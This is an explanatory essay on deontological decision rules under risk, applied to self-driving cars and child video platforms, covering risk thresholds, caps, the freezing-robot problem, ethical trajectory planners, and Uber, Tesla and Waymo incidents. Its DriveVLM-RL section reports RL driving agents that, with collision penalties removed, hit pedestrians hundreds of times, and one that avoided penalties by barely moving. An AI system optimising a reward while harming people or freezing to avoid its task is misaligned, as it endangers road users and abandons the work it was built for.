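In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney argues that a threshold need not be arbitrary, and derives one from stochastic dominance, a way of comparing risky options. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, if one ticket pays $1 when a coin lands heads and another pays $2 when it lands tails, the tails ticket dominates. Both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2. It is hard to see any reason to choose the heads ticket.

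In Tarsney's main example, someone has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Without a promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise ranks above all ordinary benefits, written +∞, and breaking one ranks below all ordinary costs, written −∞. If the probability of a promise is 0.5, the chances of reaching each level are:

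| Value of at least | Painting | Game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +∞ | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting is always at least as likely as the game to reach any given level, so it dominates. If the probability of a promise drops to 0.49, the game has a 51% chance of reaching 20 and painting only 49%, so neither option dominates. The comparison therefore sets the threshold at 0.5 without anyone having to choose it.

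It is also far too lax for a car. Tarsney accepts that a judge should not convict someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent, and he allows that stricter principles might be justified on other grounds, but the probability limit would then have to come from those principles.

The derivation also relies on treating a kept promise as a supreme good. A car that stays behind a cyclist only avoids hurting someone, which is not a comparable achievement. If staying behind is worth 5 for certain, it cannot reach 20, so it dominates overtaking only when a collision is certain. For a simple prohibition, the argument therefore yields the rule that almost never applies.

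Tarsney responds to the skier case by judging each choice separately. Shooting both skiers with one bullet still counts as two choices if the marksman could have spared either one. If the marksman can only shoot both or neither, there is one choice, and the threshold forbids it. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive. On a video platform, this approach would mean that 1,000 videos could each pass when a child picks them one at a time, but fail as a fixed playlist.

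Tarsney accepts this because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Suppose it is permissible to run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each do so, although the chance that at least one innocent person dies is 99.996%. It seems that one person may also take those thousand risks over a lifetime, or all at once, or by pressing a single button. If so, it is hard to explain why that person may not kill ten named people to save 10,000, which an absolutist has to forbid. Tarsney rejects the step from a thousand separate choices to a single choice.

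A threshold on the probability of harm creates a problem for a company that makes driving software. Releasing the software seems to be a single choice that covers millions of manoeuvres, some of which will almost certainly injure someone. A threshold applied to that choice would forbid the release, however careful each manoeuvre was.

### Keeping priorities without a fixed threshold

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that strict moral priorities can give satisfactory guidance under risk if they draw on more of decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his approach uses a priority order and ignores small probabilities. Like the tolerance in the video example, it treats a chance of injury below, say, one in a million as zero. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this strategy discounting and says it can help absolutist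 theories, among others.

Software that rounds one small risk to zero will also round a million of them to zero. If each risk has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm and they are independent, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 63%. Designers would have to combine the risks before rounding, which requires them to decide which risks to group together.

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach discusses another approach, which caps the total value of benefits. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, the value of saving lives can never exceed 100 units, while killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify killing an innocent person for certain. If the killing is only probable, the benefits can justify a risk of at most 10% (100 ÷ 1,000), and less if the benefits are smaller. A car's designer could cap the value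 of a quicker journey at 1 unit and set the value of a death at −1 million. No time saving would then justify more than a 1 in a million chance of killing someone, and a saving worth a tenth of a unit would justify at most a 1 in 10 million chance.

This is more sensible than a bare threshold, under which a car may take the same risk to save one second as to save ten minutes. But somebody still has to choose the bound, and it is unclear why one passenger's saved minute should count for less because other passengers have saved a minute too. Lee-Stronach replies that the value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong. Happiness that a society gains by torturing a child, for example, may have little or no moral value. The reply is persuasive in that case, but less so for a minute saved on a journey that hurts nobody.

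We must also decide whether a bound applies to a single act or a series. Suppose a manoeuvre gains half a unit and has a 1 in 2.5 million chance of killing someone, which is an expected harm of 0.4 units. It passes because the gain is larger than the expected harm. If a million such manoeuvres are judged together, the bound limits their total gain to one unit while their expected harm is 400,000, so they fail. In his thesis *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) acknowledges that an approach of this kind needs a principled account of whether to evaluate individual acts or sequences.

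### Weighing harm by its probability

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute priority. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight p × W. This is the weighted penalty from the video example, but Huemer offers it as a moral theory.

The skier problem then disappears. If shooting one skier is worth the risk, so is shooting both, because the benefit and the expected harm both double, whether it takes one bullet or two. The weight given to a death can also be high enough to rule out very small risks. Suppose a manoeuvre saves three seconds and has a 1 in a million chance of killing someone. If a death counts as the loss of 700,000 hours, roughly an 80-year life, the expected loss is 42 minutes. Saving three seconds would justify a risk of only about 1 in 840 million.

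Absolutists object that, at that weight, saving three seconds for each of just over 840 million passengers outweighs one person's death, even though no passenger would notice the gain and the person who dies gets no benefit. Tarsney thinks deontologists who adopt this kind of calculation give up most of what made their view distinctive. Huemer answers that rights can still have enormous weight and give way only in extreme cases, and he sees no evidence for treating them as absolute.

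Weighing is practical for designers because the total stays consistent however the software divides up its decisions. But W is still difficult to choose, and the estimated probabilities may be wrong, as they may be under a cap. With a limit on recorded injuries, designers can at least discover a bad estimate.

### Limits per act, per person and on the whole

Designers who keep a limit have to decide what it applies to. Suppose a hypothetical platform has 10 million child users who each watch 10,000 videos a year. The table shows what happens under each limit if the platform uses its whole allowance and the risk is spread evenly.

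| Limit | Chance that a given child sees an unsuitable video in a year | Unsuitable showings in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 for each video | 63% | 10 million |
| 1% a year for each child | 1% | About 100,000 |
| 1,000 showings a year on the platform | 0.01% | 1,000 |

A limit on each act is the easiest to apply, because the software can check it immediately. But its strictness depends on what counts as one act. Suppose a car replans ten times a second and is allowed a 1 in a million risk of injuring someone each time. Over an hour, its chance of injuring someone could reach 3.5%. If the same limit applies to each five-second manoeuvre instead, the hourly chance is at most 0.07%. A company could therefore publish the same figure for two cars even if one was about 50 times as dangerous as the other.

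A limit for each person fits the idea that rights belong to individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Aboodi, Borer and Enoch used such a limit to argue that you may shoot both skiers in the skier case, because neither faces too high a risk of being wronged. The problem returns when several risks fall on the same person, such as a child who watches thousands of videos. A platform can keep a running total for each account, but a car usually can't do the same for each pedestrian because it has no record of whether it passed the same person yesterday.

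Huemer's main objection is that a limit on the risk to each person can allow great harm when many people are at risk. He imagines a soldier who can end a war in several ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took. One is to shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Another is to let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. With a limit of 10% per person, the soldier may not shoot the man but may destroy a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of dying. On the imaginary platform, even a limit of 1% per child allows about 100,000 unsuitable showings.

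A limit on the whole fleet or platform controls the total, but not who suffers the harm. All 1,000 showings could go to children who watch in a language that few moderators understand. Such a limit also has the odd effect of making the standard for one decision depend on the risks taken in earlier ones. Huemer describes a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent. If each jury has a total allowance of 5%, this one now needs to be 99% sure to convict, while a new jury needs to be only 95% sure. In the same way, a fleet that used up its allowance by November would have to drive more cautiously in December, even if the roads were no more dangerous.

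An operator can avoid much of this by dividing the total in advance. If it accepts one injury in 100 million manoeuvres, it can start by limiting the average risk of injury to 1 in 100 million per manoeuvre. This also partly answers the complaint that thresholds are arbitrary, because the limit on each act follows from a total that people can debate. The total still needs to be justified, and revised as the fleet grows, because a fixed number of injuries becomes a stricter standard with every added car, while a fixed rate allows more injuries. Where the system can track individuals, a further limit for each person keeps the harm from falling mostly on a few people.

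### The freezing robot

A strict limit can also stop a machine altogether, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a crowded square and may take only paths with a collision risk below 1 in 100,000. On one path, each of the 20 people nearby has a 1 in a million chance of stepping in front of it. The combined risk is about 1 in 50,000, so the robot rejects the path. Every other path through the crowd is also too risky, so the robot stands still, and recalculating a second later gives the same result.

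People usually make room for a robot that moves forward slowly, so a planner that doesn't predict this will overestimate the risk. Even with better prediction, every path can still exceed the limit if the crowd is large enough.

The robot stops because its designers treated standing still as risk-free. Lee-Stronach describes the general form of this mistake, which is to defend an absolute rule by saying that doing nothing is always allowed. If every action carries some risk of wrongdoing, the rule will then always require people to do nothing. If a car's planner counts the danger of stopping in a motorway lane, every option may exceed the limit.

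Lee-Stronach gives a medical version. A doctor has thirty patients who all need treatment. Drug A has a 90% chance of suiting each one, and drug B is much less likely to suit any of them. Giving everyone drug A is the best plan, but the chance that it suits all thirty is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the doctor must first eliminate every plan with more than a 95% chance of harming somebody, that rule eliminates even the best plan.

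He argues that the problem with a fixed limit is that it depends only on the risk of an act, not on the alternatives. If a dangerous drug is a patient's only chance of survival and the other drug is certain to kill, a rule that forbids both is useless, and the doctor should give the first. The same reasoning supports having a car fall back on the least harmful option when every option exceeds the limit.

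Falling back on the least harmful option can excuse bad planning. A car that enters a blocked junction may get stuck across a lane of traffic, where even the least harmful option is much more dangerous than the limit allows. The planner therefore has to count the risk of getting stuck as part of the risk of entering the junction.

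## Weighing progress against risk in ordinary driving

Most of a car's choices between progress and safety are small, such as how closely to follow a van or when to pull out past a cyclist. The rule for making these choices determines a fleet's total risk and who bears it. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) set out one such rule in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their planner estimates the risk each trajectory would impose on each road user and then weighs those risks against speed and comfort.

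### From trajectories to risks

The planner generates a set of trajectories and calculates their risks. It groups them by whether they meet its requirements, scores each one in the best available group, and follows the one with the best score. It repeats this process a moment later.

Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. To estimate the probability, a neural network first predicts where every other road user will be at each moment, giving a most likely position and a bell curve of less likely positions around it. The planner then calculates the chance that the car would overlap with each road user. This estimate accounts only for uncertainty about other people's movements, not for detection errors.

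The harm estimate starts with how much a collision would change each party's speed. For road user A in a collision with road user B, the change is:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. Suppose an 1,800-kilogram car at 50 kilometres an hour runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle and is riding at 20. The cyclist's speed changes by about 28.6 kilometres an hour and the car's by 1.4. A second formula turns this into a harm between 0 and 1:

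H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to US crash records so that H follows the probability of a serious injury. The term c_area reflects which part of the vehicle takes the impact. They fitted separate coefficients for vehicle occupants and vulnerable road users, and left out property damage and personal traits such as age and gender.

A trajectory's risk varies from moment to moment, and the planner uses only the highest value, because adding the values up would count the same possible collision many times. The drawback is that driving alongside a cyclist for five seconds can score no worse than doing so for one.

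### A limit with a fallback

The planner has a maximum acceptable risk, R_max. It may choose a trajectory above this limit only when no trajectory meets its requirements. In one of the paper's illustrations, overtaking some cyclists exceeds R_max, so the car stays behind them. When at least one trajectory is valid, the planner minimises:

J_total = J_risk + J_mobility + J_comfort

The mobility cost rises as the car makes slower progress, and the comfort cost rises with harsh acceleration. When no trajectory is valid, the design uses only J_risk. It therefore applies a cap to each trajectory, compares those that pass using a weighted penalty, and falls back on a priority order when none pass.

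Geisslinger and colleagues leave the value of R_max to public debate. They suggest today's human drivers as a first indication, but expect people to demand much more of a machine.

### Sharing out the risk

The risk cost has four parts:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| J_B, total risk | The average risk across all road users |
| J_E, equality | The average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
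| J_M, worst case | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1 |
| J_R, responsibility | Each person's risk multiplied by their share of responsibility, r |

The preprint misprints the last term of the equation as J_B, which would cancel the first term. Its text makes clear that J_R belongs there.

Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in three ways, and the worst-case and responsibility terms are the same for all of them.

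| Trajectory | Risk to occupant | Risk to cyclist | Average | Difference | Sum at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Q | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0 | 0.0035 |
| R | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |

P has the lowest average risk, so a planner that minimised total risk would choose it. If equality had the same weight as the average, the planner would choose Q. Compared with P, Q raises the occupant's risk by 0.0025 to lower the cyclist's by 0.0015.

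Giving weight to equality can also make the planner choose badly. If Q is unavailable, the planner ranks R above P, even though R makes the occupant five times as likely to come to harm and does nothing for the cyclist. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Here, the planner avoids the problem and still ranks Q above P if equality has between an eighth and a half of the weight of the average, because R ranks above P only when equality has more than half.

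In ordinary driving, risks may be a few thousandths while the harm of a possible collision may be 0.5, so the worst-case term would otherwise outweigh everything else. Raising the harm to the power γ reduces it. At γ = 10, for example, a harm of 0.5 counts as about 0.001.

The responsibility term gives less weight to the risk of someone who creates danger. The planner works out the area each road user could reach without breaking traffic rules, and holds them responsible for a collision outside it. It also assigns some responsibility to drivers of heavy vehicles and to a driver who could run into the car ahead. Geisslinger and colleagues want to deter people who would step in front of an autonomous car knowing that it will stop. They keep the responsibility value r below 1 so that everyone's risk still counts, but concede that software may not be able to tell a careless pedestrian from one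 who is running for their life.

J_B divides by the number of road users, but the preprint's formula for J_R doesn't. With five road users, the total-risk part of the cost would therefore fall as a person's risk rose if their r were above 0.2. An implementation has to divide both terms in the same way.

### What the planner did in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran three planners through 2,000 simulated scenarios. Some came from recorded traffic, and researchers had built others by hand to be dangerous. The "selfish" planner minimised only the risk to the car itself, the "standard" planner ignored risk, and the ethical planner gave its principles equal weight.

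Nearly all the risks were close to zero, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone. The risk to the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner put other people, especially vulnerable road users, at much lower risk. The results from the simulated crashes were less clear. There were few crashes to compare, and the harm to other road users was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners.

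The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility term out of the test. They also left the final weights open. In *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, Wei and Wang (2023) reran the planner in 2,000 scenarios from the same collection and compared it with their own version, which added a penalty for high total risk and used a better prediction network. Their version completed 78% of scenarios instead of 71%, and total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16, but harm to vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45. Wei and Wang suspect that their weight on total risk was too high, but the experiment can't confirm this because they changed the prediction network at the same time.

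### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A designer can avoid probabilities altogether. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driving technology, did this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns common-sense rules into formulas. A car must not hit the car ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way, it must take care where it can't see, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. The minimum following distance is:

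d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The formula assumes that the front car brakes at up to b_max, and that the rear car accelerates at up to a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b_min or harder. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

If two cars are travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, with a response time of half a second, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared, the rear car has to stay about 23 metres back. If its designers assume that it will brake at 6 instead of 4, the distance falls to 14 metres. RSS is a filter, so it doesn't allow a shorter gap however much time that would save, but choosing these numbers still involves a trade-off with progress. Very cautious values would leave gaps that other drivers keep filling.

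Under RSS, no collisions happen if everyone follows the rules and the assumptions hold. If others break the rules, the car may still crash, but it won't be at fault. This gives engineers and courts a clear standard that doesn't depend on estimating tiny probabilities, but it doesn't help choose between two permitted trajectories when one is riskier for a cyclist. Geisslinger's planner compares their risks directly, though the comparison is only as accurate as its probability estimates. A developer could use both, with RSS to filter out trajectories that break the rules and the risk cost to rank the rest.

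### Learning to stay under a cap

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a driving agent with a cap on its expected total risk cost. They calculate this cost using Geisslinger's harm formula and the first three parts of Geisslinger's risk cost, leaving out the responsibility part. Training uses a Lagrange multiplier, as in the video example.

The agent learns from recorded traffic scenes in a simulator. Its reward covers speed, progress and smoothness. It gains 25 points for arriving, loses 10 for hitting a vehicle, and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road. Dangerous moments are rare in this data, so the software replays the moments with the largest prediction errors more often.

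Li and Okhrin tested the agents in 75 scenes held back from training. Some agents counted the risk to everyone and others only the risk to the car. The cap in this table is 0.6, the strictest they tried.

| Training | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Fixed penalty, everyone's risk | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Cap, car's own risk only | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Cap, everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

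The agent with no risk cost still lost points for every crash, but it imposed more than five times as much risk on others as the agent in the last row. A penalty for crashing gives no signal about near misses. In one scene, a cyclist rode along a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The agent with no risk cost tried to overtake with very little room, while the agent with the cap on everyone's risk stayed behind.

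Even an agent that counted only the car's own risk put others in less danger, because avoiding a collision protects everyone who would have been in it. But this isn't a reliable way to protect a cyclist, because hitting one may pose little risk to the car. In the earlier example, the collision barely changed the car's speed.

Setting a cap doesn't ensure that training will meet it. When Li and Okhrin removed either the special replay or the network's memory of past moments, the agent exceeded the cap during training. The risk to others in the tests rose to 0.165 without the replay and 0.213 without the memory. The results also varied widely between scenes, and the figure of 0.071 had a standard deviation of 0.074. The best agent still had three moments of high risk with less than two seconds to a possible collision. The simulator gave all the agents perfect information about their surroundings,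 which no real car has.

### When hitting someone costs nothing

In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) retrained three agents in the driving simulator CARLA without any penalty for collisions, to test what the agents would learn. The run continued if an agent hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, but ended if it hit a vehicle.

ChatScene-PPO, an agent whose reward favours smooth driving, hit vulnerable road users 556 times on average over its training. It completed more routes than the other two agents, and Huang and colleagues conclude that it largely disregarded both people and vehicles. The missing penalty may not explain all of this, because ChatScene-PPO already drove dangerously with the penalty in place. Its vehicle collision rate was 0.817 then and 0.813 in this test. Huang and colleagues do not report how many people it hit when the penalty was in place, so the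 size of the change is unknown.

The other two agents learned partly from software that compares camera or overhead images with written descriptions. VLM-RL, whose description of danger was "two cars have collided with each other on the road", was the best of the three at avoiding vehicles and the worst at avoiding people, whom it hit 608 times. DriveVLM-RL, the researchers' own system, also used a model that described hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. It hit people 476 times, the fewest of the three, but by the end of training it covered about 38% less distance per run than ChatScene-PPO, so its advantage per kilometre may be small or absent. It still hit at least one person in 27% of its latest runs.

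Huang and colleagues also tried the opposite reward, which failed too. Their agent lost a point for each collision and gained nothing for driving, and it travelled an average of 1.5 metres on the test routes. Like the freezing robot, it avoided risk by barely moving.

### False alarms and faster modes

This trade-off arose in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her earlier path each time, which made its predictions of her path unreliable. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

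Uber's software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. At the impact speed of 39 miles an hour, a car covers about 17 metres in that second. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

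The worry about false alarms was reasonable. Suppose a test car perceives one false emergency every 100 miles and meets one real emergency every 100,000. About 999 in every 1,000 emergency stops would then be unnecessary, and each could cause a rear-end crash. But a delay also slows the response to real emergencies. Uber relied on a human safety driver to intervene during the delay, and she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

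Tesla lets drivers choose how its Full Self-Driving software balances progress against risk. The software, which a human driver must supervise, offers profiles that range from cautious to assertive. One version let cars roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour, but only if it detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less. Tesla's engineers had in effect replaced a legal rule with their own estimate of when breaking it was safe. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety, judged that failing to stop raises the risk of a crash. In 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars to disable the feature, and said it knew of no crashes caused by it.

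In October 2025, Tesla released a driving profile called "Mad Max" that drives faster and changes lanes more often. NHTSA asked the company for information and said that the human driver remained responsible. A setting like this lets drivers choose the level of risk for pedestrians, although only the drivers save time. Geisslinger and colleagues are open to individual preferences, but want all road users to agree on the weights.

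### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed the cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do. The software in some cars then classified them as blocking the bus they had stopped for, so they moved off to clear its path.

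Both aims were sensible, but the software ranked them in the wrong order. Waymo updated all its cars by 17 November to prioritise staying stopped for the bus. In December it formally recalled 3,067 driving systems. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo said its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

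NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later case with a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Even with the correct priority order, a car can break the law if it has the wrong facts. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so a car that is better than the average driver could still break this law often.

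In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

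Similar faults appeared elsewhere in 2026. In May, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. In July it recalled 3,871 systems because cars had driven into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that some had failed to recognise the zone and others had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo's remedy changed these priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that by the end of November the company had recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

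A car can also follow every rule and still go too fast for the circumstances. After a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, NHTSA began to examine whether the car had been driving cautiously enough, given the time of day and the children nearby. A risk estimate of the kind Geisslinger and colleagues propose might settle that question where a speed limit can't.

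### How to check a safety claim

Serious crashes are so rare that a good record may be luck. If a car has a probability p of a serious crash in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After n miles with no serious crash, one can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

The rule makes claims about deaths hard to prove. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

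Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same cities. By its count, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about 3 instead of 58. The gap is too large to be luck, since a count of 3 is compatible with an expected count of at most about 9. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% lower and those that injured cyclists were 86% lower, so the cars do not appear to protect their passengers at the expense of people outside.

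The evidence is weaker for single cities. Three of them had no serious-injury crashes, and the rule of three gives these upper limits:

| City | Million miles | Upper limit per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

By this measure, Waymo is clearly safer than human drivers in Los Angeles and probably safer in Austin. In Atlanta, it has a perfect record over 8.6 million miles, but its true rate could still be worse than the human rate.

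The human rate is also difficult to establish. Many people never report minor crashes to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human figure for injuries upwards, using a national estimate that about 32% go unreported. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries. It weights the human figures towards the areas where its cars drive most, but can't adjust for the time of day. The human drivers include people who are drunk or distracted. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober drivers, but nobody records how many miles sober drivers drive. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where two of the 2026 recalls arose.

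None of these objections seems large enough to reverse a 95% difference on city streets. But the figures average over years of software, and each new release can bring a new fault. At the human rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, a release would have to go about 14 million miles without one to show that it was better than human drivers. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, according to NHTSA, so this would have taken about seven weeks. The school bus fault in the August release caused no collisions, so crash counts would not have revealed it. Waymo's engineers found it because they were tracking how often the cars passed stopped buses.

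## Deciding what a car does when every option causes harm

When every trajectory would hit someone, a filter rejects them all, so the planner must rank the violations by how bad they are. Geisslinger's planner does this by comparing the trajectories' risk cost. Another approach is to rank the rules themselves.

### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method they used for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv. Each rule gives every possible outcome a score for how badly it breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. A speed rule that scored 1 for any speeding would treat one second above 45 kilometres an hour the same as ten minutes above it. Once the car had to speed at all, the rule would no longer restrain it. Censi and colleagues therefore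 score the time spent above the limit, optionally multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car still brakes when it can't prevent the collision.

A rulebook puts these rules in order of priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some rule of higher priority. No outcome counts as infeasible, so the planner can always choose one, even when all of them are terrible.

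The rules in a rulebook can be partially ordered, with some left unranked against each other. Suppose a stationary vehicle blocks part of the lane. The car could stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane line and pass with plenty of room. If getting past has the highest priority, stopping comes last, but the other two options stay unranked until somebody decides whether clearance or lane-keeping matters more. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because regulators can fix the priorities they care about and leave the rest to manufacturers. A manufacturer may add priorities between unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank or add new rules at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes can reverse a preference already in the rulebook.

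nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, by the researchers' estimate, including one against scaring farm animals.

In one experiment, researchers fed the planner of a Renault Zoe false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The Zoe was travelling at 34 kilometres an hour and could not stop in time. When the planner scored every collision by the Zoe's expected speed at impact, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to slow down. The researchers then gave avoiding at-fault collisions priority over avoiding collisions that someone else had caused. This time the Zoe stayed in its lane, where the impact was faster but the other vehicle was at fault for driving the wrong way.

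Ranking fault this way can make a car choose the more harmful collision. Suppose it can either scrape a parked van at 5 kilometres an hour, which would be its own fault, or hit, at 40 kilometres an hour, a pedestrian who has crossed against a red light. A planner with only those two collision rules hits the pedestrian. Placing a rule against harming people above both would prevent this, and Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their illustrative hierarchy. But if that top rule has a finely graded score, near-ties become a problem again, as they did when a strict priority order picked video E.

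The planner also has to find the best trajectory, which is harder than ranking a few given ones. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes software that first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. If there is none, it relaxes rules according to their priority and keeps the violations as small as possible. Physical limits, such as maximum braking, stay fixed. When a pedestrian walks into the lane, for example, the car may drop below the minimum speed or leave its lane to avoid a collision. The software can also assess a trajectory afterwards, and fails it if another trajectory would have broken the rules less.

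### What braking achieves

Suppose a person steps out 10 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The speed at impact is given by:

v² = v₀² − 2bs

Here v₀ is the starting speed, b the braking rate and s the distance left. The car hits the person at about 21 kilometres an hour. Because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, only 17% of the original energy remains. Small changes to the case make a large difference:

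| What the car does | Speed at 10 metres (km/h) | Energy left |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at once from 50 km/h | 21 | 17% |
| Brakes from 50 km/h a quarter of a second later | 34 | 46% |
| Brakes and swerves from 50 km/h | 29 | 34% |
| Brakes at once from 45 km/h | 0 | 0% |

A car that swerves slows down less because steering and braking share the tyres' grip. If the car uses 4.8 metres per second squared to move sideways, it has 6.4 left for braking. In a simplified calculation, it moves about two metres sideways over the 10 metres. That is enough to miss the person, but it reaches anything beside them at 29 kilometres an hour, compared with 21 if it had only braked. Swerving is clearly right if that space is empty, but if another pedestrian is standing there, the car hits them harder than it would have hit the first person.

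These figures support the simplest of the rival decision rules, which is to brake hard and stay in lane. Braking reduces the harm whoever is in front, and other people can predict it. The planner also doesn't have to identify the people in front in a fraction of a second. But under this rule, an empty robotaxi that could steer into a wall and hurt nobody would stay in lane and hit a pedestrian. Hard braking can also endanger people behind.

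Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg's *How to Brake?* (2025) studied that second problem in a simulation of three heavy vehicles driving in a line. The first makes an emergency stop, the third brakes as hard as it can after a delay, and software controls the middle one. The vehicles share their speeds, positions and braking capacities by radio. Harm in each collision depends on the square of the closing speed, and the lighter vehicle suffers more of it.

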